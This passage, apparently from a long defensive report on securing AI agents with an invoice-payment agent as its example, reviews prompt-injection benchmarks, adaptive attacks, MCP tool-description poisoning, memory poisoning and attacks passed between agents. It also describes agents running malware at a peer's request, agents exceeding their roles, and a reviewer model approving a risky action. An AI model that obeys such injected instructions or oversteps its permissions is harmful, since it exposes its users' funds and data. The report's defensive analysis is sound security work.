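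| Chrome's agent | Whether an action serves the user's goal, and which sites are relevant | Confirmation before visiting listed sensitive sites, and a ban on model-written addresses that aren't known and public |

Replacing the agent's model with an attacker's script shows where each product relies on judgement alone. In Codex, the sandbox would confine most of the script's actions. In one snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. But the reviewing agent alone decided whether to allow the other 720, and it approved 713. OpenAI's *Auto-review* correctly stresses that the sandbox's limits don't change, but the reviewer is the only defence when the agent asks to act outside them.

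Claude Code's "hard denies" have a similar weakness. The classifier should never approve an action that sends secrets outside, but it first has to detect that the action does this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

For the invoice agent, a classifier on incoming mail is a useful extra layer of protection for payments, because code still takes the account number from the supplier record if the classifier fails. When a colleague has disputed an invoice by email, the model's judgement may be the only defence. The company could reasonably rely on that judgement for a £50 payment it can recover later, and have a clerk read the emails before it pays £40,000.

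## How often injected instructions still succeed

A company that lets an agent make £50 payments on a model's judgement needs to know how often a stranger's text can override that judgement. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, a single attack succeeded about 0.1% of the time. In another test in the same document, 9% of attempts succeeded. The tests used different attackers and tasks, so neither figure is much use in a threat model without a note of how the testers measured it.

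### What AgentDojo measures

Many of these tests follow the template of *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark used for CaMeL and FIDES. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants a summary of unread emails sent to the team lead, and the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The attacker's text sits where outside text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email or a file.

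When the agent finishes, ordinary code, rather than another model, checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's tasks as if the user had requested them, because an agent that can't use the calendar shouldn't be counted as resisting an attack when it fails to leak calendar data.

Researchers score usefulness and attack success separately because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. In Zhang and Lu's tests, PIGuard came close to this by leaving most tasks unfinished.

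The weakness of the original benchmark is its attacks, which *AgentDojo* describes as relatively simple. They are also public and don't change, so a developer can tune a defence until it stops all of them, but a real attacker will write different ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says weak attacks "do little to inform us" about a system's susceptibility. In one of Google's own attacks, a model suggests injections, guided by a score from the target system. Google then tests the resulting injections on a varied set of conversations that the attacker hasn't seen.

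### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference a better attacker makes. They tested 12 recent defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, against the attack they thought most likely to beat each one.

In each round of the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposes attack texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the promising texts. In the reinforcement learning version, the researchers also use the scores as rewards to train the model that writes the attacks. They tried a version based on the target's internal calculations too, but found such methods unreliable. They also ran an online competition in which more than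 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | Above 95% for both, compared with as low as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ; Circuit Breakers | Every case tested |
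| Filters | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly deal with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round the developer's rules. The other ten defences are relevant to prompt injection. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

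A success rate of 95% here doesn't mean that 95 of the next 100 malicious emails will work, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score, which a company wouldn't normally show to a stranger. The underlying models are also old. Even so, a success rate of 1% or 2% for fixed attacks is almost useless for predicting how a determined attacker will do. PIGuard's 1.2% in Zhang and Lu's tests is much less reassuring given its 71% here, even though the two studies used different agents.

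Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also point out that experiments cannot prove a defence robust, only show that serious attempts to break it have failed.

### Rates for current models

Developers have partly adopted this advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 cites the study, warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security", and reports both kinds of test.

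The fixed test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking models. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked from the competition entries because they worked on several models. Fable 5.1 had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against it with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came when the agent operated a computer through its screen.

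Two details make these results harder to interpret. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Other safeguards were also active, and in about half of the coding runs they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded about equally often whether or not the request was passed on.

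The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are in the test set. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September the set had new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. The rules on switching to older models had also changed, which may explain part of the increase.

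For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran the attacker against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The probes in the table are Anthropic's classifiers for tool results. All four models had extended reasoning turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
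|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but the ranking is still informative. Fable 5.1 resisted Gray Swan's fixed attacks better than Opus 5 but did worse than it here, and Sonnet 5, which is less capable than both, did best. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its agent more resistant. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines whether comparisons made with one kind of attack hold for another, using 13 models on AgentDojo.

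Anthropic has since released newer models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but adds that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. An outside figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a test that the security vendor PromptArmor published in November.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks modelled on ones its researchers found in real products. Attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against Fable 5.2, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 4.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, under a setting marked "k=5", where k usually stands for the number of attempts. The margins of error run from about 2 to 4 percentage points, so Gemini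 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is probably real, but the difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. The results don't include Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. PromptArmor advertises the test as having the highest success rates against leading models, so the attacks were probably chosen because they work.

Figures from different developers are rarely comparable. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with the 31.5% success rate Anthropic reported for attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI tested known attacks on one type of input, whereas Anthropic tested an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments, without safeguards. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 was nearly nine times safer, as subtracting 0.963 from 1 might suggest. One developer's results can also vary with how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's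 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack arrived directly in the chat and higher ones when it arrived through tools or outside content, which is how it would reach an agent that reads email.

Results reported "with safeguards" can also reflect very different levels of protection. In Anthropic's tests, the original safeguards on its browser extension did almost nothing, reducing the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%. The company later improved them.

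The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, which gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point about the company's own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

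### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
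| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A model that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once in 100 attempts. If its failure rate is cut to a tenth, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. That reduction is valuable, but an attacker can easily send more emails.

Published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% with ten, which is close, but 99% with a hundred, which is far too high. It also overestimates success in the adaptive coding test, where 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 with probes succeeded. At that rate, independent attempts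 would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the actual attempts broke 18.

This happens because an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed in half of all scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts will compromise about 43% of the scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% rate. A company whose agent is in the weaker half faces an 87% chance of compromise, and it can't tell from the average which half it is in. The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

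The formula may also understate the danger, because an attacker who sees what failed can improve the next attempt. To avoid being noticed on the target's system, a fraudster can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent, and test wordings until one works reliably. The company then receives a single email, and its risk depends on the success rate of the fraudster's best attack, which may be far above the average for the earlier drafts.

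Attempts on different companies are also linked. If 5,000 companies run the same agent and every copy reacts identically to an email, sending it to all of them gives the attacker no more chance of at least one success than sending it to one, but an email that works on one company works on all 5,000. Companies' data differ and the model's output varies randomly, so the real result would fall somewhere between identical reactions and full independence.

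### When a low rate can move a boundary

A team can also solve the formula for the highest success rate per attempt it can accept. If it expects n attempts a year and will accept a probability q that at least one succeeds, that rate is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n), which is roughly q/n when q is small.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent expects 100 malicious emails a year. It is considering letting the model choose the account for payments of up to £40,000, and will accept a 1% chance a year of losing one of those payments. The attacks' success rate would then have to be no more than about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of 3/n, showing this would take 30,000 attacks without a success, all as good as a real fraudster's. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. This is a very good result, but the rate is still seven times too high, and the attacks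 weren't designed for that model. The company should therefore keep taking the account number from the supplier record.

Similar reasoning applies to contract text, since the company can't retrieve prices once a competitor has read them. Code should continue to control where that text may go, because no published injection success rate is low enough to justify leaving that decision to the model.

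For small, reversible actions, a system can reasonably rely on the model's resistance to injected instructions alone. If a model decides which invoices a clerk sees first, and attackers try about 100 injections a year, a 1% success rate puts about one invoice a year in the wrong place, and a 10% rate puts ten. Either is tolerable, and a rule in code would probably sort the invoices worse.

The £50 payments fall in between. At a success rate of 1%, 100 malicious emails a year would cost the company about £50, less than it would pay a clerk to check every small invoice. But the number of attacks may not stay the same. Once fraudsters learn that one email in a hundred earns £50, they might send 10,000 and collect £5,000. The company can let the model approve individual payments if code limits their total to, say, £200 a month. This limits its losses to £2,400 a year, however many attacks succeed.

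Before relaxing any rule, the team should measure how often injected instructions succeed against its own agent, using the tools, reasoning setting and safeguards it will actually deploy and an attacker that adapts to them. These tests mostly count cases where outside text makes the agent do a separate task for the attacker, so a model could score zero on all of them and still believe the email about the printer's new bank details.

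## Whether an agent may trust other agents, tool descriptions and its own memory

A model that accepts the email about the printer's new bank details as true may repeat the claim to the payment agent, which then receives it from another agent inside the company instead of from a stranger. The claim can also be saved as a note and retrieved a month later. Some designers trust such internal sources, while others want a check at every handoff because text inside a system often came from outside it.

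### Sender, permission and content

When people say that one agent "trusts" another, they may mean authentication, authorisation or soundness. Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes what that sender may request. Soundness means that the content is correct and free of somebody else's instructions.

Software can authenticate agents fairly well. The sending agent signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Without signatures, a claimed identity may be unreliable. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that identify agents by editable fields such as a name or type, so a compromised agent can enter the name of a trusted one.

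A signature doesn't help if the sender has been manipulated. An agent that follows instructions in a fraudster's email signs the resulting request with its genuine key. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that attacks can spread from agent to agent without the attacker accessing the channels between them, because each compromised agent passes the instructions on in its ordinary messages.

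Suppose such an agent signs a request to pay the printer £2,000 into a new account. The request passes authentication but fails authorisation if the rules let the agent name a supplier but not an account. If the request instead names the printer's usual account, but for a job the printer never did, it passes both checks and only its content is wrong.

Authorisation can also fail when everyone is who they claim to be. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, when it should have been limited by the employee's permissions.

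### Eighteen models and three routes

The best-known evidence on trust between agents comes from a University of Calabria study, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). It tested 18 models current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent that could type commands into a terminal, and the researchers tried to make the agent install malware on a test machine.

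The command reached the agent by one of three routes: a user typed it, a retrieved document contained it as hidden text, or a second agent read such a document and passed the command on. The researchers tried six prompts on each route, with up to three runs per prompt, covering 108 combinations of model and prompt.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
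| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 |

All 18 models obeyed a peer at least once, but the difference between peers and users is much less dramatic across all combinations of model and prompt. The peer route worked 81% of the time and the user route 74%. The gap was large for some of the more resistant models. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six prompts when they came from a user, one when they came from a document and five when they came from a peer. Llama 4 ran it for none of the prompts from a user or a document, but for four from a peer.

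Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be right, but the experiment varied more than who sent the command. The receiving agent's system prompt told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, which made carrying out their requests part of its task. The wording also differed. When the command came from a user or a document, it was surrounded by suspicious demands, such as to ignore everything the model knew, whereas the calling agent passed on only the command. A model that refuses the first version and runs the second may be reacting to the demands rather than the sender.

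The researchers also gave three of the models narrower tools. With a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds, the peer route failed every time because the receiving agent kept only the computer's address. The user and document routes still worked. With a file-search program that can also run other programs, the peer route worked again on all three models. A team can control what a tool can do much more easily than how a model treats other agents.

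### Newer models

*When Context Gets Root*, from August 2026, is the closest test on newer models. It tests six coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. The agents mostly refused when the instructions were in a project's files. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted three known kinds of attack on every goal. Gemini CLI did worst, carrying out 7 of the 13 goals under one of those attacks.

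The results reversed when the main agent delegated the task to a sub-agent. Within ten attempts, the attacker achieved all 13 goals on all six products. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 32% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex.

In this case, the orchestrator had presented the task as a message from the user, which ranks above file contents in the instruction hierarchy. Nothing in the sub-agent's context showed that an agent had written the task, so the sub-agent treated it as the user's request rather than another agent's. The same mislabelling affected the model that reviews risky actions. In one run, that model correctly rated an action as high risk but approved it because the user seemed to have explicitly allowed it.

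These models already have successors, but a better model may not help much when the orchestrator mislabels the model's input. Developers can fix the labels, which requires the orchestrator to record that a delegated task came from an agent and which outside text that agent had read before writing the task.

Evidence is mixed on how models treat requesters that identify themselves as AI agents. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. When the requester claimed to be an AI agent instead of a human, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for these requests and rose by a factor of 1.4 for requests that shifted no power. Each test was a single written request with no tools, a setting quite different from that of a sub-agent with a terminal.

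*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found the opposite for personal data. Four older models, including GPT-4o, were given private records and requests designed to extract them. The models leaked data in 83% of cases when the recipient was a human and 95% when it was an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the reply had to be in JSON. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human engineer also increased leaks, so a technical setting may matter as much as the recipient being a machine.

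Rank may also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents assigned a lower status complied more often with unsafe requests from agents of higher status. This is a concern for the common design in which an orchestrating agent gives orders to sub-agents. If a model's caution varies with the topic, the format and the job titles in the prompt, a team shouldn't rely on that caution as the check between two agents.

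### Tool descriptions

Agents also read text that comes with their tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The software puts these entries in the model's context so that the model can choose among the tools. Whoever runs the server can therefore write into the context before the agent has called a tool.

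In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated an attack that used a tool description. Its test server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files, including a key for logging in to other machines, and send their contents as an extra argument. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, followed the instructions, and its confirmation box didn't show the whole argument.

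In another Invariant demonstration, a tool description from one server made the model send messages to the attacker when it used a different server's email tool. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. Invariant also warned that a server could show a harmless description until the user approves it, then replace it with a malicious one.

Tool descriptions can also influence which tool the model picks. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites ToolHijacker, an attack that plants documents in a tool library so that an agent selects the attacker's tool. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often, and they recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language.

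The November 2025 version of the MCP specification contains several rules that bear on these attacks:

- The agent's software must get the user's consent before it invokes a tool, and should show the user the arguments.
- It should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.
- It should validate a tool's results before they reach the model.
- A server must accept only access tokens issued for that server, and must not forward them to other services.

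According to the specification, the protocol can't enforce its security principles by itself, so security depends largely on each developer. The exception for trusted servers is also risky because it bases trust on who runs a server rather than on what it sends. A reputable server can start sending malicious descriptions after a break-in. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tests agents against MCP servers that become malicious only after a number of tool calls, a change that a review at installation can't catch.

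A stricter approach is to have a person read each tool description once and store a copy. Ordinary code then disconnects the tool if its description changes. This prevents silent replacement, but the reviewer may still miss something. Code should also prevent one tool's description from affecting another tool's important arguments, for example by taking an email's recipient from the user's request.

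### Memory as a delayed crossing

Outside text saved to an agent's memory crosses a trust boundary twice, first when it enters the memory store and again when it enters the model's context in a later session. The second crossing often goes unchecked because the agent wrote the memory entry itself.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this on ChatGPT in September 2024. Text on a web page made the assistant save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made the Mac app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server by putting them in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but Rehberger pointed out that a website could still plant a memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke agents within ten days in July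 2026.

Stored goals and scheduled tasks are riskier than stored facts, because the orchestrator later presents them to the model as instructions. *When Context Gets Root* reports tests of four such features in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and the attacker achieved all 13 attack goals with each feature. In some of the products, the reviewer also did not receive evidence of the attack. In Claude Code, for example, the model that reviews risky actions never received the text of a scheduled task.

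The authority of stored text can depend on which product loads it. Many coding agents automatically read a project file called AGENTS.md. Codex gives this file the same authority as a user's message, while Kimi and OpenCode give it more. A team that switches from Codex to either of them therefore raises the file's authority, even if its contents stay the same.

A user should have to confirm any stored text that will later act as an instruction. For other notes, a record of sources is more useful than a signature, because a signature doesn't show whether a stranger influenced the agent that wrote them. If a team deletes a malicious email, any notes the agent made from it remain, and the team needs the record to find them.

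### The procurement agent

The procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners shows how several of these faults combine. The organisation evaluates an agent's broad permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who uses a minor tool to turn the agent into a confused deputy can then change contracts and approve payments under a trusted name, and the logs look normal.

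The table places a boundary at each failure. The rules and mechanisms combine the agencies' general recommendations with the methods of earlier sections.

| Failure | Location of the boundary | Rule | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the permissions after deployment | Agent to finance, email and contract systems | Each request needs permission for the present task | A policy engine decides on every request |
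| A compromised tool influences the agent | Tool result to context | A tool's text can't authorise an action | The orchestrator labels results, and code checks the labels before a payment |
| The attacker borrows the agent's authority | Requester to agent | Requesters get only what they could do themselves | Code looks up the original requester's permissions |
| Other agents accept its outputs | Agent to agent | The receiver confirms important facts | The receiver's code compares the message with orders and contracts |
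| The logs look normal | Agent to audit log | Each entry names the requester and the source of the request | A separate service writes the log, and agents can't edit it |

If the organisation can build only one of these at first, it should probably be the policy engine. The others mostly deal with particular ways of misleading an agent, but a check on every request limits the damage however the attacker gets in. The engine has to make a new decision each time. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on saved authorisation decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components, which lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

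### One trust zone or a check at every handoff

These checks take work to build and maintain. The alternative is to let cooperating agents exchange text freely inside a shared trust zone and check only what crosses its edge. This makes sense for sub-agents that belong to one team and have the same tools and data. A check between them would catch little, since an attacker who can fool one can probably fool the other directly. The design is also simpler, and it is clear who has to fix it.

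Speed is a weaker argument for a shared zone. A check in ordinary code usually takes milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to produce its next output, so checks make handoffs noticeably slower only if another model does the checking.

Checks may also reduce the number of tasks that agents finish. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* introduced Multi-CaMeL, the version of CaMeL for several agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attacks succeeded against it on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. The article also reports that, on a separate benchmark, agents using Multi-CaMeL completed on average 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each individual agent. Many companies would accept that reduction for agents that handle money.

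*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system. The attacks could make two-thirds of the agents exceed their role in at least one way, even though their system prompts told them not to. Four defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Signing messages and tracking their provenance reduced injection between agents by 91%, and limiting each agent's tools to its role eliminated privilege escalation. These results come from one system and a fixed list of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the defences would probably do better. The result for limiting tools should hold up best, since an attacker can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have.

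A shared zone has the exposure of its most exposed agent and the privileges of its most powerful one, so Meta's Rule of Two should apply to the whole zone. Suppose one agent reads strangers' email but has no access to private data and no tools, while another reads company records and makes payments but takes messages only from the first agent. Each satisfies the rule on its own, but if they exchange text freely, the pair has all three properties that the rule says no unsupervised agent should combine.

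Agents can reasonably share a zone if they have the same owner, the same exposure to outside text and the same privileges. If any of these differs, handoffs between them need a check. ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls between them. They also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions. This adds little protection if the agents run the same model and read the same poisoned record, because they will probably make the same mistake.

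### Credentials that narrow at each step

Code at a handoff needs a reliable way to know what the sender may request. Delegated credentials provide one. When an agent passes on part of a task, it also passes on a credential that covers only that part. If Pₖ is the set of actions that the credential permits after k handoffs, the rule is:

Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ

No agent can give another more authority than it received. Suppose an employee asks the procurement agent to order some leaflets, and that agent asks a payment agent to pay for them.

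| Holder | Supplier | Limit | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Any approved supplier | £10,000 | One day |
| Procurement agent | The printer | £3,000 | One hour |
| Payment agent | The printer | One payment of £2,400 | Five minutes |

The payment system checks the entire chain before it pays. If a stranger's text takes over the payment agent, the most the agent can do with this credential is pay the printer £2,400. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that every delegation between agents have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, and that the system revoke extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. The MCP rule on tokens serves the same purpose, because a server that could forward its token to another service would extend its own authority.

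Delegation gets harder when an agent works for many people at once, because it holds several credentials and something has to decide which one applies to each request. Hardy's compiler had no way to express this choice. If the model chooses, an attacker can inject an instruction to use the credential with the highest limit. The orchestrator should instead attach the credential that came with the task and keep the others out of that session.

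## Whether human approval works as a boundary

A credential can limit an agent to one payment of £2,400 to the printer, but it can't show whether the printer did the work. Many designs leave that question to a person, who sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. Human approval works as a boundary only if the person can recognise bad actions and reliably refuses them.

### What crosses the boundary

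The person asked to approve an action receives a description of it and returns a decision. The team can examine both flows as it would any other on the diagram.

| Question | Weak design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person see? | A short description | The tool, every argument and where the data came from |
| Who wrote it? | The model | Ordinary code, working from the call that will run |
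| What can the person verify? | Nothing outside the prompt | Orders, delivery records, a phone number on record |
| What runs after approval? | Whatever the agent sends next | Only the call the person saw |
| What happens on refusal? | The agent tries another way | Code blocks the action and close substitutes for it |

A summary written by the model is untrusted output like any other. If a fraudster's email makes the invoice agent request a payment, the same email can make it describe the payment as routine. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that acted may also write the justification, and that a concise summary can hide the decisive step. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception.

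Ordinary code should build the approval prompt from the tool call and show the whole call, unlike the confirmation box in Cursor that left out part of an argument. The arguments can also contain text written by a stranger. A payment reference copied from an invoice might read "approved by the finance director", so the prompt has to label it as text from the invoice.

Even the exact tool call can look harmless to the person approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Injected text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

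The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
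| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two prompts could be chance, since only 20 people used each. Stating the combined effect also makes the person rely on the software that computes it. In a separate test, that software missed 13 of 120 violations, so Hossain and colleagues want every statement linked to the recorded events behind it and any missing evidence marked as missing.

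A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Refusals need as much care as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If a clerk refuses a £4,000 payment, the agent shouldn't be able to request two payments of £2,000. Anthropic explains that when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the model receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. But an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, so for the invoice agent, code should lock the invoice until a clerk reopens it.

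### How often people catch a harmful action

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users were careless. Measuring how closely users pay attention requires testing how often they approve requests known to be harmful.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

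The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, raising the block rate by about half a percentage point. A reviewer who has only the same text as the classifier is unlikely to add much.

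People did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. The short session and plain-language descriptions probably helped. Participants may have approved some of the seven because they wanted them. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

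Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Such rules protect people only if they settle the decision in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% of such actions overall.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that approval is often superficial. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. People aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than people who weren't. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests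 carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Neither sample is representative, and people may overstate their diligence.

Sandboxing can reduce how often people are asked for approval, which saves time and leaves them less tired. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

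People also need evidence that would reveal the fault. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) kept testing and examining the agent's work, but their checks didn't give them the evidence they needed to find a hidden defect. The clerk who releases the invoice agent's payments has the same problem.

### The case for a person and the costs

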